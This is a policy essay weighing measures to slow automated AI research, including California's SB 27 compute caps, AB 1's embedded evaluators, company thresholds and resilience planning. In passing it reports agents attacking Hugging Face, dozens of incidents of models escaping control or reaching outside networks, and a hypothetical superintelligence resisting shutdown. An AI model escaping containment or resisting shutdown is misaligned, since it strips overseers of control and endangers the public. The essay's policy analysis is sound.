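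Chan and colleagues list pacing requirements that a developer might have to meet before continuing, such as showing that it reliably monitors its automated research, consulting a broader group of people, or keeping the increase in its models' capabilities below a set amount in each period. Governments could confine some research to networks with no outside connection, and prepare with data centre operators to pause particular workloads during an incident. Tax incentives, prizes and grants of compute could steer effort towards safety work and treatments for neglected diseases, which would keep some of the benefits that a ban might delay.

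Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance, because a sudden acceleration would leave no time for ordinary lawmaking. They do not propose numbers for the limits, and they warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

### California's SB 27

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would turn several of these ideas into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it in California on 7 December 2026, the same day as the moratorium bill SB 11. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, but they also criticise the bill at length.

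The bill's main duties fall on any "very large frontier developer". This means a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

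These companies would have to publish monthly reports on their frontier models' capabilities and how they divide their compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the compute categories as reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also include staff surveys, with estimates of how much AI speeds up employees' work. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, but Lifland and colleagues point out that verification would not become compulsory until 1 October 2028. Until then, the state would largely have to trust the companies' own figures.

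From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of a company's compute that could be used for frontier AI research. Training, experiments and running AI agents for research would all count towards the cap. The bill does not yet give the percentage, so it is unclear how strict the cap would be.

A waiting period would start on the same date. For some time after last changing a frontier model, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to improve frontier designs and training methods in any important way. The hospital from the earlier example could buy a new coding agent while the developer's own researchers were still waiting to use it on the next model. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank as well.

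The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also set a minimum amount of compute that each company must devote to safety. A cap alone does not guarantee any safety work, because a company could sell all the compute it no longer used for research.

The office could also impose speed limits, which Mowshowitz expects could extend to absolute limits on capabilities. A speed limit could slow progress from better algorithms as well as from more computing power, because it applies to the result of research rather than to one input, as the cap does.

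Anthropic reports that the length of task the best models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Under a hypothetical speed limit, the office could order companies to return to the slower trend. A model that handles 12-hour tasks today would then be followed after a year by models that handle tasks of about 39 hours, instead of 96. To enforce the limit, the office would need a reliable measure of capability, and existing measures are already becoming less reliable.

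Companies that broke the rules would face court orders and fines, but no criminal penalties. The maximum fine for each violation would be the greater of $1 million a day and a share of worldwide annual revenue that the bill does not yet specify. A million dollars a day would do little to deter a company that Fortune reports is worth almost $1 trillion, so the deterrent depends on how large a share of revenue the bill sets.

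### How much time a cap would buy

Because the cap is a percentage, it rises and falls with the company's total compute. Consider an illustrative lab that has 100 units of compute and uses 60 of them for research. A 30% cap would allow it 30. If the lab's total doubles every year, 30% of the total is back at 60 units after one year:

| Year | Total compute | Research with no cap | Research with a 30% cap | Research if the cap halves every year |
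|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 240 | 120 | 30 |
| 3 | 800 | 480 | 240 | 30 |

Research under the fixed cap doubles every year, just as it would have done without one. It simply runs a year late. If *s* is the share a lab used before the cap, *c* is the capped share and *D* is the time in which its total compute doubles, then

delay = D × log₂(s / c)

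In the example, the delay is 1 × log₂(60/30), or one year. A 15% cap would make the delay two years. If the lab's compute doubled every six months instead, the delay from the 30% cap would be only six months.

The delay in results might be shorter still at first, since a lab builds on all its earlier research. Suppose the illustrative lab had always spent 60% of its compute on research and had doubled its total compute every year. One year after the cap began, its cumulative research compute would be only about five months behind where it would have been without the cap. The gap would eventually approach a full year. The lab might also use the 30 units it could no longer use for research to serve customers, and spend the added revenue on new chips.

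To lower the rate of growth, the office would have to keep reducing the percentage. The cap would be 15% after one year and below 4% after three, as the last column of the table shows. The office could make these reductions through the quarterly reviews, but the companies would have a reason to fight each one.

A one-year delay could still be valuable. It would fall within the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, and it would come before the most capable models. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 as a whole might gain "a year or so" if things go very well.

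The waiting period slows research in another way, and would matter more as automation increased. Suppose a fully automated lab needs two months to build a successor. If the successor can begin research immediately, the lab completes 12 generations in two years. With a six-month wait, each generation takes eight months and the lab completes only three, although older models could keep making improvements during each wait. Today, while people still choose the experiments and step in when agents fail, losing the newest model for six months would slow a lab much less. Lifland and colleagues like combining the two measures because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would slow it after full automation.

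Their main criticisms are that companies may be able to get around both limits, which exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and that the limits may take effect too late. One of the group's forecasters gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, a month after the bill would take effect, and the others expect one later that year.

### Examiners inside the companies

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day as SB 27, relies more on inspection than on pacing. It would strengthen SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about such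 incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

Under AB 1, developers would report loss-of-control incidents to the government within 24 hours, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, the bill counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to consider how a model might affect the developer's own research before using it internally. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

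Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would also have to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, but under AB 1 the state would assign them, so a developer could not choose a friendlier evaluator or dismiss one after a critical report. If both California bills passed, AB 1's evaluators might notice a false compute report in the long period before SB 27's verification begins.

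Three federal proposals cover similar ground. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that Transformer published in December 2026, describes them as follows:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when models harm third parties by unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
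| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing in Amodei's sense, but most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. MONITOR's approval requirement would apply only at release, so it would not cover internal research.

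### The companies' own thresholds

Developers already have policies that attach conditions to AI research ability. They revise these policies often, but the 2025 versions show what they considered a warning sign at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be completing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The framework calls for stronger security at High and, at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

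Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical rate, and another for models that could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on AI. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a lower threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for models that can dramatically accelerate progress.

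These thresholds concern the right subject, but some take effect late. A company that waits for several months of research at five times the normal speed will respond only after the acceleration has happened, and three months at that speed produce more than a year of progress. Comparisons with 2024 also get harder each year, because hardly anyone at these companies still works without AI. Above all, each company measures itself and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient, as the fate of Anthropic's 2023 pledge suggests. Supporters of pacing therefore want a regulator or an embedded evaluator to decide when a developer has crossed a threshold.

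### Who gains from pacing

Many critics distrust the proposal because of who makes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change this, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Other critics dismiss warnings about AI's dangers as hype.

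This general suspicion cannot settle whether the warning is true, and some of the evidence does not fit it. The people who signed the July statement came from rival companies, and most of them do not run a company. SB 27 would restrict the largest companies and exempt small ones, so it would not protect the leaders by imposing paperwork that only they can afford. Mowshowitz argues on these grounds that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

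The critics are right, though, that pacing could let the leading company keep its position. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A proportional cap would have much the same effect. A lab with four times as much compute as its nearest rival would still have four times as much for research, and neither could overtake the other by giving research a larger share. A newcomer could grow freely only until its spending reached a billion dollars in a year. This is a reason to choose the rules carefully and to have a public body write them, rather than rely on a private agreement among the companies, which would look much like a cartel.

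Public control also risks the favouritism that Chan and colleagues describe. An office that can adjust caps every quarter needs discretion to keep up with the technology, but it could use that discretion to help a favoured firm. Applying one published percentage to every large developer would make favouritism easier to see, but it would also make the office less able to respond when one company is plainly more dangerous than the rest.

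### What a conditional promise is worth

Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably do the same does not require it to slow down today, because nobody can yet verify a slowdown. Every company can make the same promise and carry on as before while it waits for the others.

Whether such promises could work depends on what each company would do if its rivals slowed down. If two developers both prefer a shared slowdown to every other outcome and race only because they fear being left behind, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Proof that the other has slowed is then enough to get each of them to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would most like to race while the other slows, so somebody also has to punish cheating. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which suggests a prisoner's dilemma.

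Defenders can reply that Anthropic has done more than promise. It has brought in embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay on 30 November. The company gave something up to take these steps, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they do not commit it to doing the same next year.

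A better reply is that the promises help make a binding law possible. If the leading companies say they would slow down together, legislators can hold them to it by imposing the same limits on all of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, supported SB 27 on this basis. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports him saying that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because nobody has the time and none will risk falling behind. A law that slows all of them removes much of that excuse. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, likewise wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, as Newsweek reports. A fair test of the companies' sincerity is whether they support such a law once the blank percentages are filled in.

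No American law would bind a developer in China, however, so some people who want a much longer slowdown think domestic pacing is inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

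Amodei and Lifland thus disagree more about how long it will take to learn to control these systems than about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A domestic law such as SB 27 could provide a useful part of the extra time if one or two years would be enough, but if the work needs a decade, it could at best give governments a little longer to negotiate.

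## The case for building without limits

Opponents of limits argue that during the years Amodei and Lifland want to gain, patients would go without better medicine and rivals would catch up. Few of them oppose all rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on science and technology policy, published a reply by its president, Daniel Castro. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside the development of more capable systems, and he objects to a ban that would stop that development.

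Castro opposes limits because delay would harm people and because of competition with China. Other opponents add that governments could abuse the power to halt research, and that automated research may be the quickest way to make AI safe.

### What a year of delay could cost

Castro says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers the benefits of advanced AI already tangible and many of its worst risks speculative. He gives no figures, but a rough calculation is possible for medical research. About 60 million people die each year. If faster research would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths.

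The inequality Δp × L > C allows a comparison with the danger. If C is the number of lives lost to a year's delay and L is the world's population of eight billion, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than C / L:

| Share of deaths that faster research would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify the delay |
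|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

A 1% benefit would justify a risk of only 0.0075 percentage points, which is less than one chance in 13,000. The 100% case supposes that AI could prevent nearly every death, including deaths from old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that possibility seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. People who also value future generations would put L far above eight billion and accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly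 and then pause briefly before putting it to full use, so he does not quite recommend building without limits.

Opponents of limits can also argue that regulators have a reason to delay longer than the public interest requires. An agency that approves a dangerous system will face hearings and lawsuits. But patients who die because a treatment came two years late usually never learn that it could have been available sooner, so nobody blames the agency.

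### Rivals who would keep building

Castro expects China to keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. This argument is stronger if automated research accelerates itself, because a country six months ahead when its research became fully automated might soon be years ahead. Supporters of a ban who fear an intelligence explosion therefore have a particular reason to care which country has one first.

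But coming first benefits a builder only if they can control the result, so Castro's argument depends on his view that loss of control is a speculative danger. It is also an argument against one side stopping alone, not against a joint limit that each side could verify, which Castro does not discuss.

A law's effect also depends on what it restricts and for how long. A country gains from a general-purpose technology largely by using it in hospitals, offices and factories, and a limit on a developer's internal research does not restrict that use. If SB 27 delayed American developers by a year, they would fall behind only if their lead was shorter than a year, and Castro does not estimate that lead.

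### A government that can stop research

An agency that can halt research can decide which company wins. Chan and colleagues raised this danger for pacing mechanisms, and it grows with the agency's powers. Established companies may use the process against newcomers. In much of the United States, for example, a hospital needs state approval before it adds beds or expensive equipment, and its competitors can often object. A licensing agency for AI models would give the largest developers a similar way to obstruct newcomers. A government could also exempt its own military and intelligence agencies and end up with the only unrestricted systems in the country, or it could approve a model in exchange for answers to political questions that it likes.

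Governments already pressure AI companies without a licensing agency. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Opponents of limits can cite the dispute as an example of how officials would use the power to license training runs. Supporters of limits can answer that the lack of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic, and that a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

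Unrestricted building can also concentrate power. The first company to automate its research might gain an advantage that no competitor, voter or court could correct. The fear that officials will abuse their power is therefore a better argument against giving them discretion than against every rule. It is a strong argument against Khanna's agency, which would decide who may train a model, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents within 24 hours.

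All 20 members of the G20 advised against creating new regulators for AI alone when they endorsed the Carolina Principles at the start of September 2026, Forkast reports. Existing agencies would instead apply the rules of their own sectors, so no single office would control the technology. Under this approach, a health regulator could judge the hospital's dispensing software, but no sector regulator is responsible for a developer that uses one model to build the next. Less than three weeks later, the leaders of three G20 members, Germany, Canada and Australia, signed the appeal for control of frontier AI, so endorsing the principles did not mean rejecting all limits.

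### One rule for the whole country

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a cap in California would slow research that the other 49 states might want to speed up. The Great American AI Act would take that decision away from the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the bill in June, as Roll Call (2026) reported. In an op-ed quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they argued that rules should be uniform because the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50".

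The draft's Section 121 would bar, for three years, state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That wording would almost certainly cover a cap on research compute such as SB 27's, but probably not a state rule about which AI-written code a hospital may run, because such a rule regulates use.

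The draft would still place duties on developers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists requirements for transparency, critical safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also describes a federal centre that would write voluntary standards, and reports that the White House is sceptical of strict requirements on companies. None of these measures would slow research. States would lose the power to control its pace for three years, and Congress would not have used that power itself. Roll Call noted that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over pre-emption.

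### Automated research as safety research

OpenAI wrote in September that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment is the work of keeping AI to its intended aims. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, but a developer could run as many copies of an automated one as its computing power allowed. OpenAI also expects such systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents.

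The argument works only if automation speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous models. Suppose that safety researchers complete *S* units of work a year and that dangerous models are *T* years away. If automation makes safety research *a* times faster and capability research *b* times faster, the models arrive after *T* / *b* years, and

safety work finished in time = S × T × (a / b)

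When *a* and *b* are equal, researchers work faster but have proportionately less time. They finish no more than they would have without automation.

Some safety work, such as finding security flaws, should speed up a great deal because a program can check the results. In Anthropic's experiment, agents far outperformed two human researchers on a problem that came with a scoring rule. The hardest safety questions have no such rule. If an automated researcher reports that its successor is trustworthy, somebody has to judge the report, and a mistaken report may look like a sound one. Other work, such as passing laws or watching how a model behaves over months of use, hardly speeds up. OpenAI warns that nobody can assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

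A developer can raise *a* by giving safety research more agents and compute, but competition discourages this. SB 27 would let California require developers to do so, and the bill's waiting period exempts safety and security work. Such selective limits would raise *a* and lower *b*, so anyone persuaded by the safety argument has a reason to support them.

Builders can object that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. The same method made chatbots useful enough to sell. A law that had restricted it as capability research would have held back safety as well.

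OpenAI does not conclude that builders should be free of limits. It wrote that its reasons for automating research do not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and it wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards it.

### What AI has added to science and software

The most striking new results are in mathematics. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians proved this "local smoothing" conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about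 how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025.

OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at the same time (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Hundreds of papers relied on this hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. Faster algorithms may now be possible, but researchers still have to find them and put them to use.

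Mathematical results from AI have become cheap. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

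Few of these results will help anyone soon. One of the most important results limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced, and Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it because the computer methods it improves are already fast. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. People who value knowledge for its own sake will still count the proofs as a large benefit.

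Evidence on the rest of science is less dramatic. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, examined about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 40 hours a week and reinvests all the time saved would get about a fifth more research done.

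However, Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu, that nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and shifting towards safer questions. These findings are based on the scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for a company that sells AI, although a growing backlog does not make the product look good.

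A similar study from OpenAI is more useful for showing how scientists use AI than how much they gain from it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. They also report that 98% of 250 survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, but the respondents were guessing about an imaginary discovery ten years away (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026), so the figure does not measure any acceleration.

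The gap between activity and results is widest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Programmers can now produce far more code, but somebody still has to decide what to build, then test and review the code and persuade people to use the software.

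### When trials and adoption set the pace

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for a job of which only some parts get faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

A drug might take ten years to reach patients: two for design and analysis on computers, and eight for laboratory tests, clinical trials and approval. If AI sped up the design and analysis tenfold, the drug would arrive after 8.2 years. If AI made them instantaneous, the drug would arrive after eight years, only about ten weeks sooner.

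Supporters of building without limits have two good answers to the objection that slow clinical trials would limit the benefit of faster research. First, AI could also improve the trial stage, above all by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. Second, if nobody can discover a drug without a more capable model, delaying the model by a year delays the drug by a year, however long the trials take. The delay matters less in fields where laboratories already have more promising hypotheses than they can test, because a new one usually has to wait unless it is good enough to test first.

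Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applied similar reasoning to whole fields after analyzing 207,000 research sessions. It estimated that present AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every non-physical step, output could rise 15 to 16 times, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for programmers. By Amdahl's formula, a sixteenfold gain is possible only if no more than about 6% of the work stays at its old speed. Few laboratory sciences come close to that, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that full automation would do most for fields that are not closely tied to treating patients.

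### Benefits that would survive a limit

Much of what Castro wants to protect does not require self-improving AI. Scientists save their seven hours a week with models that already exist. Some of the most valuable tools in biology are specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. A ban on self-improvement alone would affect different benefits very differently:

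| Where the benefit comes from | Example | Effect of a ban on self-improving AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models that exist now | Hours saved on analysis and writing | None |
| Better models, from research that people direct | Proofs beyond the reach of today's public models | Small, if developers may still use AI as an assistant |
| Models that only self-improving AI could build soon | Automation of nearly all non-physical research within a few years | Loss for as long as the ban lasts |

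Better models bring gains. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on a problem in quantum computing theory that he had left open in 2016. It made little progress, but about a month later OpenAI sent him a proof. OpenAI may have used more computing power than Yuen did, so it is unclear how much a better model contributed. Still, a law that froze development would probably have prevented some mathematical results of this kind.

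Castro's objection is strongest against the bill he was answering, because Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced development. It is weaker against SB 27, which would delay better models, and weakest against a narrow ban on AI that builds its own successors. Even a narrow ban could affect people who want only today's abilities. OpenAI expects automated research to lower the price of advanced AI, so under such a ban a hospital that cannot afford a coding agent now would have to wait longer for one it can afford.

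How much benefit a narrow ban would sacrifice also depends on how much automated research speeds itself up. If the speedup is slight, people directing the research could build much the same models almost as soon, so the ban would sacrifice little benefit and prevent little harm. If the speedup is large, the ban would hold back the greatest benefits along with the greatest dangers.

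## The case for keeping alternatives instead of limiting the systems

The speed of AI research matters less if the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on progress in the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect this. They published the essay in November to announce a nonprofit that will study these human and organisational bottlenecks.

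They concede that advanced AI is a transformative technology, and they expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes their first trial, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to pursue the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since August.

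Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that a new capability changes little until somebody builds a product around it, organisations rearrange their work and regulators adapt. That argument would hold even if the result were better. In medicine, people who expect AI to cure most diseases soon tend to overlook clinical trials, while sceptics point to the trials and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators should change.

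They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and cite the resistance to self-driving cars. On this view, keeping alternatives means keeping enough capacity to refuse a system, replace it or recover when it fails, which does not require keeping every old job. That capacity is part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls societal resilience, the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The report describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested, and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

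In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer resilience to restrictions. They argue that keeping dangerous models in few hands depends on a single chokepoint. Openly downloadable models follow the best closed ones within months, and one cheaper training method could defeat this approach. They compare the problem to the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites during it.

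This reasoning is weakest for automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not need to wait for organisations to adapt. Frontier developers do not need to wait either, because they have already reorganised their work around agents and mostly do not need permission to use a new model on their own research.

### What an alternative consists of

Institutional alternatives let someone outside an AI system check, overturn or redo its work. Human review is the most familiar, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) specifies that reviewers need the authority to override a recommendation and recover from an error. Authority alone may not be enough. The paper cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice made people's diagnoses less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital could therefore have reviewers record their own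 diagnosis before they see the system's.

A right of appeal gives a similar power to the person a decision affects. If the hospital's software excluded a patient from a drug trial, the patient could ask a doctor to reconsider. The right is worth little unless the hospital still employs a doctor who can judge the case without the software.

Public research capacity keeps alternatives available on a larger scale. A university with its own computers, data and staff can repeat a company's experiment or pursue a question that no company would pay for. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers will have the access that safety research needs.

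Other alternatives are practical, and each can decay without anyone noticing:

| Alternative | What the hospital would keep | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can do the work unaided | Two engineers who can repair the dispensing software by hand | They spend all year supervising agents and get out of practice |
| A second supplier | A contract with another AI company, and tests showing that its agent can do the job | Both suppliers come to depend on the same data centre |
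| Maintainable code | Software that a newcomer could understand and change | The agent adds code faster than anyone reads it |
| A rehearsed manual procedure | Paper drug charts, and a day each year when the wards use them | Staff change and nobody repeats the drill |

A withdrawal in June 2026 showed how suddenly a customer might need an alternative. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had to disable both for every customer to comply. Fable came back on 30 June, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports, but Mythos came back only for a select group of government-approved American organisations.

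The disruption was probably modest, because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital that had kept its previous model working could have switched back to it the same evening. A second American supplier might have been less useful, because a backup supplier protects a hospital only from failures that don't affect both suppliers at once. In the same month, OpenAI limited its own new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

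The sudden withdrawal of an AI system is easier to notice than a gradual decline in its decisions. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lending model whose decisions get worse as a bank takes on a new kind of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no problem. A fallback therefore needs a trigger as well as staff. The hospital would have to decide in advance how many errors should prompt the switch, and someone would have to keep count.

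### When standby staff are worth their cost

Consider an illustrative hospital group that spends $2 million a year on standby staff. If its AI system failed or the supplier withdrew it, the group would lose $60 million without these staff and $15 million with them. They save $45 million each time, so if *p* is the chance of a failure in any year, they pay for themselves when

p × (60 − 15) > 2, or p > 2/45 ≈ 4.4%

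That is about one failure every 22 years. This assumes the staff always succeed. If they were out of practice and succeeded only half the time, they would save an average of $22.5 million per failure, and the threshold would double to 8.9%. If regular drills cost another $300,000 a year and raised the success rate to 90%, the threshold would fall to 5.7%. The drills alone would be worth their cost at any yearly chance of failure above 1.7%, so a group that already pays for standby staff would be wrong to save money by skipping drills.

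### Harm that a fallback cannot repair

The calculation counts only the hospital's own financial losses. Standby engineers can restore last month's dispensing software, but a patient may die of an overdose before anyone notices the fault. The hospital's backups also would not protect people who never used the system, for example if a developer lost control of an agent and it attacked another country's power grid.

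*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. Let *p* now be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let *Q* be the probability that, if it happens, humanity survives with a working civilisation and meaningful control over its future. Then

risk of permanent loss through such a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

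Prevention lowers *p* and resilience raises *Q*. If *p* is 2% and *Q* is 50%, the risk is 1%, and raising *Q* to 75% reduces the risk as much as halving *p* would. But if the catastrophe is a superintelligence that resists every attempt to shut it down, *Q* may stay close to zero whatever people prepare, and only prevention would help much.

Public defences can reduce some harms from AI systems, even for people who never used them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to make a pathogen. These measures work regardless of who built the model or whether its developer obeyed the law.

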